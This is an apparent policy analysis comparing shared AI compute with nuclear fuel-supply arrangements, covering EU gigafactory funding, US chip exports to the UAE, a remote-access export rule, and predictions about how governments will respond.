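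The EU hopes to raise €30 billion for the gigafactories, about a third of it public, but much of that money is uncertain. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that EU funding is capped at €500 million or €1 billion per site, depending on the type, for a total of €5 billion across all seven. National governments must at least match the EU's share. By the end of July, 18 of them had pledged about €3 billion in total and nine had pledged nothing, according to Politico reporting cited in Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. The Netherlands had said in March that it had no room in its budget. Open Future counted only about €1 billion of the EU's own contribution as firm. EuroHPC has since extended the deadlines for bids, to 30 December for the large sites and to February 2027 for the medium ones.

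Europe will host these chips and decide who uses them, but American companies will probably supply most of them. The EU has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Operators must meet EU standards on data protection, safety, security and ethics, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. Those standards cover how operators run the sites and do not require governments to renounce anything. EuroHPC JU lists large-scale frontier training among the gigafactories' purposes.

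### American chips in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates made a different deal over AI than it did over enrichment. It agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in exchange for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The published terms restrict the UAE's choice of partners but not the AI systems it may build.

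The largest project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, led by G42, an AI company that the UAE's national security adviser controls. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. It costs $30 billion, about as much as the EU hopes to raise for all its gigafactories. According to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*, the UAE may import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. G42's yearly share would be enough for one of the EU's large sites.

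Washington controls these chips through export approvals, without needing to own them. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips if they met security and reporting requirements. G42 runs its American chips through a compliance system approved under American guidelines, which it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, according to a company statement in AI Spectrum India. Its chief executive also promised that G42 would match in the United States whatever it builds at home.

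In July 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed the terms. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), UAE government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies operating in the UAE can receive advanced chips without a licence. But G42 and Core42 will have to apply for renewed approval unless they become American companies by 6 April 2027.

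BIS did not explain what becoming an American company means. It might involve registering in an American state or selling a majority stake. The export-control experts in EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) had never seen such a condition. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM she expected Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring the companies. If Washington insisted on a change of ownership, the UAE would keep the data centres on its soil but lose control of the company that runs them.

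CNAS comes closer than anyone else to asking the Gulf states for restraint. It wants safeguards to stop the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in AI computing. These would limit how much compute the two countries have but leave them free to train any model within that limit.

Hosting has also exposed the chips to attack. Iranian strikes in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Reuters reports that the UAE will now probably spread the 5-gigawatt project across the country, and that officials are considering air defences and underground sites.

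### Renting chips across borders

US export rules determine which countries can host advanced chips, and since November 2026 they also restrict who may rent them. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, sorted countries into three groups. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a few close allies faced almost no restrictions. Countries under American arms embargoes faced the tightest controls, and most others fell in between. The US government never enforced the rule and withdrew it in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

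The new rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. American companies that file reports are exempt. BIS may also punish governments that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from their countries.

BIS previously advised that selling computing time was not an export, because the seller shipped nothing to the customer. Now a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The limit applies to companies based in, or owned from, Macau or any of 22 listed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that 12 million TPP equals the maximum computing power of about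 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

The licence requirement also covers chips already abroad if their operator later starts serving such a customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters must obtain evidence that the data centre checks who its customers are. If the operator won't provide it, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the restricted use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

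BIS may not have the legal power to do this. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. A data centre operator who challenged the rule could use that support against the bureau.

If the rule stands, it will also apply to any of Europe's shared facilities that use American chips. A gigafactory with 75,000 chips would reach the limit by renting a Chinese company about 1% of its capacity, or less if its chips were faster than the H100. Even if European governments agreed to admit the company, the operator would still need a licence from the US government.

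## What the nuclear record predicts for shared compute

The US government now has a say in who may rent an advanced chip in Frankfurt or Abu Dhabi, much as it once decided who could buy enriched uranium. The enrichment record can help forecast how other governments will respond, if chips resemble centrifuges in the ways that shaped governments' responses then.

### How computing differs from enrichment

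Comparisons of AI with nuclear technology do not always match the same parts. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that governments "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens training a model to enrichment, with chips as the key input that governments could regulate. A chip is more like a centrifuge than uranium because it can be reused, whereas a reactor uses up its fuel. In that comparison, computing time corresponds to separative work, and the trained model to enriched uranium.

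A utility that buys enrichment receives low-enriched uranium, which it can't use in a bomb without enriching it further in its own centrifuges. A company that rents 10,000 chips can use them directly, whether for a model that reads X-rays or for one that finds ways to break into other people's computers. The nuclear equivalent would be URENCO letting customers enrich their own uranium in its centrifuges to any level they chose. Shared compute therefore lacks the margin of safety that made fuel banks acceptable to suppliers, and its operators would have to control how customers use it.

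Compute operators can stop a customer's access at once, whereas a reactor that has just refuelled can run for a year or more while its owner looks for another supplier. A customer who rents chips has no such reserve. This makes misuse easier to stop, but it also makes assured supply harder to promise. Access to finished models can be cut off just as quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order targeting foreign-national* (2026), the company switched the models off for every customer to be sure of complying.

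A supplier that cuts off a state's access to compute can't take back a model the state has already trained. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone who holds it can copy. The state loses the supplier's chips for training its next model, but it can keep using the current one, which takes far fewer chips to run than to train. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works, reports that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* found no direct nuclear parallel to this risk. This difference weakens control more than any other because it limits what a cut-off can achieve.

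The same work warned that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Their electricity use partly makes up for that. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), published in Just Security, an American law and security journal, estimates that 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre. That is more than 3,000 times as much power as the small secret centrifuge plant described earlier would draw. Inspectors would therefore have a better chance of finding a secret site for training advanced models than a secret enrichment plant, at least while such training needs tens of thousands of chips in one place. Finding a few dozen chips that run a stolen model would be much harder.

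Using chips also teaches a state very little about making them. Pakistan could build centrifuges once Khan had brought home drawings and a list of suppliers, but a state with the drawings of a modern chip would still need a chip factory and machines that only a few companies can supply. A shared data centre is therefore much less likely to repeat URENCO's worst failure. Its users would still learn a good deal about training models, just as the operators of sealed centrifuges learn to run cascades.

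Most chips belong to private companies, whereas governments own two-thirds of URENCO and control its exports. A treaty on shared compute would bind governments, which would then have to bind firms with customers and investors in many countries. The June order suggests that binding firms is easier than it looks, at least in the United States, where one directive stopped a company from serving its foreign customers.

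Political interruptions are also more common with AI than with reactor fuel. None of the fuel cut-offs described earlier would have met the IAEA bank's criteria for help. By contrast, the United States routinely restricts chip sales by country, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the June order as an escalation in its use of export controls against foreign users of AI models. Governments thus have more reason to want guaranteed compute than most ever had to want guaranteed fuel, but the United States, which is best able to provide that guarantee, is also the government they fear will cut them off.

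### The argument over the analogy

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study early attempts to govern nuclear energy, including the Baruch Plan, for lessons about AI. They chose the case because officials knew from the start that the technology was powerful, many influential people thought it threatened human survival, and governments were already competing over it. They also list where the comparison fails. AI comes mainly from private firms, has far more economic uses, and is harder to verify, and its dangers may be less obvious than the bomb's were after Hiroshima. Because this is a single case, they advise readers to learn from how officials formed beliefs and made choices rather than from the outcome alone.

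The strongest rejection of the nuclear analogy is AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, which rests on three differences. AI is useful across the whole economy, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Exporters can withhold enriched uranium and plutonium, but AI has no comparable input, since smugglers have taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Finally, a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas AI becomes more valuable by degrees. In a 2024 critique in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the differences also outweigh the similarities, because tens of firms and countries develop AI.

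AI Frontiers overstates how well exporters controlled the nuclear input. Uranium turned out to be widespread, and several states learned to enrich it with stolen or purchased centrifuge designs. Exporters did gain time, and AI Frontiers expects chip controls to do the same. On this point, the nuclear record supports AI Frontiers' conclusion better than the contrast it draws between the two technologies does.

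The other two differences are real, and both make agreement harder. Promising not to train large models might handicap every industry a state has, whereas promising not to enrich uranium meant giving up one way of fuelling its reactors. A government can stop building bombs once it can retaliate after any attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI stops being worth having. AI also has no close equivalent of the 25 kg of uranium-235 that defines a significant quantity, so an estimate of "breakout time" for AI means little unless it is tied to a particular model size or ability.

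Hatz replies to such critics that comparing very different cases can be useful because it can show which policies are unlikely to work. She cites the Baruch Plan's failure as a warning against proposals that lock in one country's lead. The enrichment record is best used in the same way. It shows how governments behaved when others offered them access to a sensitive technology as an alternative to developing their own, and their incentives can be compared one by one with those for shared compute. It does not provide a design for an AI agency.

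### The decision model with chips in it

In the earlier model, a state buys enrichment abroad if the saving S plus the cost P of angering its main ally exceeds the expected loss from a cut-off, q × L, plus the value H that it places on latency. The model assumed that a national plant removed the risk of a cut-off. A national data centre does not, because nearly every government would fill it with imported chips. It would keep running if the exporter stopped selling, but its owner could not expand it or replace chips that failed. If r is the share of the loss that a national data centre would avoid, a state relies on shared compute if

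S + P > r × q × L + H

H also means something different for compute. A state that bought LEU gained almost no latency from it, but a state that rents compute can keep the models it trains. H therefore covers only the extra value of owning the chips, such as secrecy and freedom from the operator's rules. Renting is more attractive to the customer as a result, and other governments have more reason to worry about what the customer does.

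Suppose a small state needs the work of 3,500 chips, which would take a 10-megawatt site. At the Stargate UAE cluster's cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, the site would cost $300 million, or $60 million a year over five years. If a large shared site could do the same work for $40 million a year, the state would save $20 million a year by joining. Assume also a 5% yearly chance of a cut-off that would cost the state $100million, and that owning the chips would avoid half of this loss, or $2.5 million a year on average. Even if P is zero, the state then joins unless it values the other benefits of ownership at more than $17.5 million a year.

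The numbers for a leading state are also illustrative. Such a state already builds at full scale, so a shared site would save it nothing. If its companies design the chips, r is close to 1.

| Term | State with little compute | State with a leading programme |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving from sharing, S | $20 million | About zero |
| Expected yearly loss from a cut-off, q × L | $5 million | $200 million (1% chance of losing $20 billion) |
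| Share of that loss its own site avoids, r | Half | Nearly all |
| Value of owning the chips, H | Small, as it could not reach the frontier anyway | Very large, with no obvious ceiling |
| Cost of angering the main supplier, P | Often large | About zero |
| Choice | Shares, unless ownership is worth more than $17.5 million a year | Keeps its own, even if ownership had no other value |

China does not fit the last column exactly, because it still wants foreign chips. But Washington has restricted its supply for years, so China has less to lose by going its own way than a state with unrestricted access. American officials seem to have understood this. In 2025 they relaxed controls on Nvidia's H200 chips because they thought restricting China's supply would only give the market to the Chinese supplier Huawei, according to Reiners's (2026) article for the Center for European Policy Analysis,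 *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*.

The model leaves out the benefit of seeing rivals stop too, which could persuade a leading state. This benefit was the appeal of the 1946 plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think that radical cooperation becomes more feasible when a technology threatens everyone, but they found that support for it in the 1940s was fragile and sometimes cynical. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. A leading state would have to value its rivals' restraint more than its own lead and be able to check that they were complying.

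### If the host seizes the data centre

The risk of seizure, which shaped every plan for shared enrichment, looks different for chips. Suppose several states jointly own a data centre with 35,000 Blackwell chips, the number the US licensed for the Emirati company G42 in November 2025, and the host government sends in soldiers and expels the foreign staff.

If the host seized the site, all the chips would keep working unless the supplier had built in a way to disable them. The host could train its own models on them without reconfiguring the hardware. The partners would know at once, because the host would have expelled their staff and cut their remote connections.

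The host would still need time to produce something dangerous. By the figures given earlier, 12 million TPP equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 16,000 TPP per chip. TPP is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so an H100 can do about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. At a third of that theoretical maximum, 35,000 chips would do 10^24 operations a day. California law counts a model as a frontier model once its training takes more than 10^26 operations, which the seized site would reach in about 100 days. Blackwell chips are roughly twice as fast, so seven weeks is more likely.

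Seven weeks is much longer than the four days in which a one-reactor enrichment plant could turn LEU into a significant quantity of HEU. The host would probably take even longer than seven weeks, because it would need people who can train such a model. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists studied in the country, and many of the others might leave after a seizure. A 10^26-operation model would also probably trail the best ones elsewhere, so the host would have a capable system but would not be ahead.

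Finished models stored on the site would change this, because the partners would get no useful warning. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. The host could copy it over a ten-gigabit connection in 13 minutes, and the memory of 13 H100s could hold it. A site of 35,000 chips could hold about 2,700 copies at once. Seizing the chips along with a frontier model would be like seizing an enrichment plant along with a stock of HEU. The partners could reduce the danger by keeping the weights in another country or encrypting them with a key the host lacked.

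The seized chips would lose their value slowly. If a tenth of those still working failed each year and the host could not buy replacements, 31,500 would still work after one year and about 25,500 after three. Newer chips elsewhere would probably make the site uncompetitive before breakdowns did. An embargo on chips and spare parts would therefore limit the host's future programme but have little effect during the seven weeks that mattered most.

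Only force could work that quickly. A data centre is a large fixed target, as Iran showed in March when it hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf. Just Security reported in July that the servers there had been offline since. The host could try to move the servers, but they need power and cooling, and before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt site in the UAE took 22 months on average. In this respect, the 1946 board's idea that a seizure would serve as a danger signal suits data centres better than centrifuges, provided the partners keep no finished models in the building.

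A host could also take control gradually. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns investors that a government may change its tax, energy, data or national security rules after they have spent their money and can no longer move the site. If a host demanded a tenth of the computing time, and later a quarter, its partners would never have an obvious moment to respond.

### States far from the frontier will join first

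The model and the enrichment record both suggest that shared compute will appeal first to governments that could not build a frontier programme anyway, just as Angarsk appealed to Armenia. Membership will therefore look more effective than it is, as happened with the fuel schemes. If a government closed a serious frontier programme to join a shared one, that would be strong evidence against this prediction.

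Europe's shared computers fit the nuclear record so far. The one in Stuttgart is trying to win start-ups and small firms by offering human support and no lock-in (Faye, 2026, *Sovereign AI factory in Germany wins startups with no lock-in*). Meanwhile, France's leading developer, Mistral, is the anchor of a separate data centre near Paris, with money from the Emirati fund MGX.

The prediction needs correcting because the poorest states may not be able to join at all. Nine EU governments had pledged nothing to the gigafactories by the end of July. A study cited in NYU DRI's *The AI Race Beyond Chips* counted 46 announced AI projects in Africa, worth $12.7 billion, and found that a few global technology firms kept control of the computing. The host countries provide land and power for other people's chips, which gives them less than a Eurodif shareholder had.

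### Leading states will sell capacity and keep the final decision

Russia offered Angarsk's members less than a quarter of the plant's capacity and planned to always keep a majority stake. The United States made its fuel reserve from surplus weapons uranium. This record suggests that leading AI states will probably share spare capacity but keep their most advanced training under national control. The clearest evidence against this prediction would be the United States or China submitting its best models to a vote it could lose. Even MacAskill's proposal for an international project gives the United States 52% of the votes.

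American policy in 2026 only partly matches the prediction. Two episodes are consistent with a government that shares access on its own terms. In June the European Commission's senior digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington to sign up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. He mainly wanted a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but Reiners writes that he didn't get one. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

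The July rule for the UAE fits less well. It dropped the security conditions attached to earlier chip shipments, and according to Just Security, the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia in return. Emirati officials had reportedly promised only that G42 would become a US company with mostly American owners. Chip sales on those terms go far beyond sharing spare capacity. Washington keeps some control because G42's change is due by April 2027 and because it can revoke the rule. The better prediction is that leading states will sell almost anything to a friendly buyer but will not share decision-making power. Even that would look doubtful if the UAE kept its access after the deadline without any change in G42's ownership.

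### Access alone will not make governments drop their own plans

The fuel bank's users are allowed to keep enriching uranium, and Iran owned a tenth of Eurodif while it was installing centrifuges at Natanz. Shared compute should have even less effect on national plans, because customers can use it to train the models that worry other governments. If a government cancelled a frontier project and gave assured access to foreign compute as the reason, that would be evidence against this prediction.

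In the Gulf, Saudi officials were putting applications ahead of new models even before the war, and the Emirati AI minister described a measured expansion. Secure access can't explain this restraint, because only a first batch of advanced chips had reached G42 by July. Weak demand and a shortage of specialists explain it better. G42 will provide a test of whether secure access encourages restraint once it has large numbers of chips and can choose whether to train frontier models on them.

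Companies have behaved differently from governments. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* quotes Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's national research centre, who says most European businesses put adoption and productivity ahead of full sovereignty. Many AI products built in Europe run on American models. The Swedish start-up Lovable, which lets people make apps by chatting with an AI, sends its users' requests to models from Anthropic and Google (Kaltheuner and Saari 2026, *Europe's AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access*). Easy access seems to reduce private demand for home-grown models, much as a reliable fuel market left most reactor owners with no wish for their own centrifuges, but it has not stopped the EU from planning gigafactories partly for frontier training.

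### The hardest bargaining will be over control of the site

Iran and its critics both accepted a consortium in 2025 but could not agree on where to put it. Shared compute adds the question of who can switch off the chips. A foreign operator can cut off a customer immediately, and a host can cut off its foreign partners just as quickly, so each side has reason to want the chips on its own territory. The prediction is that governments that distrust one another will find it harder to agree on location and shutdown rules than on price.

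Washington and Abu Dhabi agreed fairly quickly to build in the UAE but disagreed over control, including whether China might get access and who would own G42. According to an earlier Just Security article, it was unclear what part G42 would play in managing American companies' chips on the same campus. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's CSET, suggests that the Gulf partnerships could become prototypes for American deals elsewhere, in which case other hosts will face the same questions.

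The war has since made the location a problem. Just Security calculates that a six-month delay, slightly higher building costs and war insurance would make a data centre in the UAE less profitable than one in the United States. But a government that wants chips within its own borders may accept a lower return, as Brazil accepted a plant that could not compete with URENCO.

The EU's gigafactories count against the prediction, because their main difficulty has been money. EU members trust one another and share courts that can settle disputes, so they worry less that a neighbour will cut off their access. They do lack control over American chips and models, but that is an issue between the EU and the United States.

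### A political cut-off will produce plans faster than data centres

Brazil agreed to buy enrichment technology from West Germany in 1975, the year after Washington made Brazil's fuel orders conditional. But most of Washington's fuel customers did not build their own capacity, because they lacked the money, the need or the freedom to defy an ally. A political cut-off of shared compute would probably lead to a burst of national plans, followed by construction only where a government already had the means. This prediction underestimates the effect if several governments begin large new spending within a year or two of a cut-off, and overestimates it if no lasting change in policy follows.

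The June order is the best test available, though Reiners doubts that it was meant to put pressure on anyone. He says the administration reacted hastily to a report that someone had got round the models' safeguards, and that export controls were the only tool it had available. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days. Fortune (2026) reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had been working to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Foreign customers had no part in that decision, whatever its motive.

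G7 leaders responded that same month by discussing a scheme for "trusted partners", as Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026) reports. On 7 July the European Commission published an action plan that, according to Sevenard and Cook's *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (2026), acknowledged that frontier AI comes mostly from outside the EU and that opaque decisions often determine who can use it. By October the EU and Canada were planning a partnership to strengthen their bargaining position.

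European researchers disagreed about what to do. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for joint investment on the model of Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe could not match models like Mythos, and would rather secure access through contracts tied to data centre investments and backed by trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen notes that Europe lacks the large data centres and electricity needed to compete.

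So far the record supports the weaker prediction. The EU had planned its gigafactories before the cut-off, and the bids, all due by February 2027, will show how much governments and investors are prepared to spend. Switching suppliers would cost less than building, and Reiners expects many Europeans to find Chinese models tempting because their makers release the weights for anyone to download. A foreign government could stop the next release but could not switch off copies already running on European computers.
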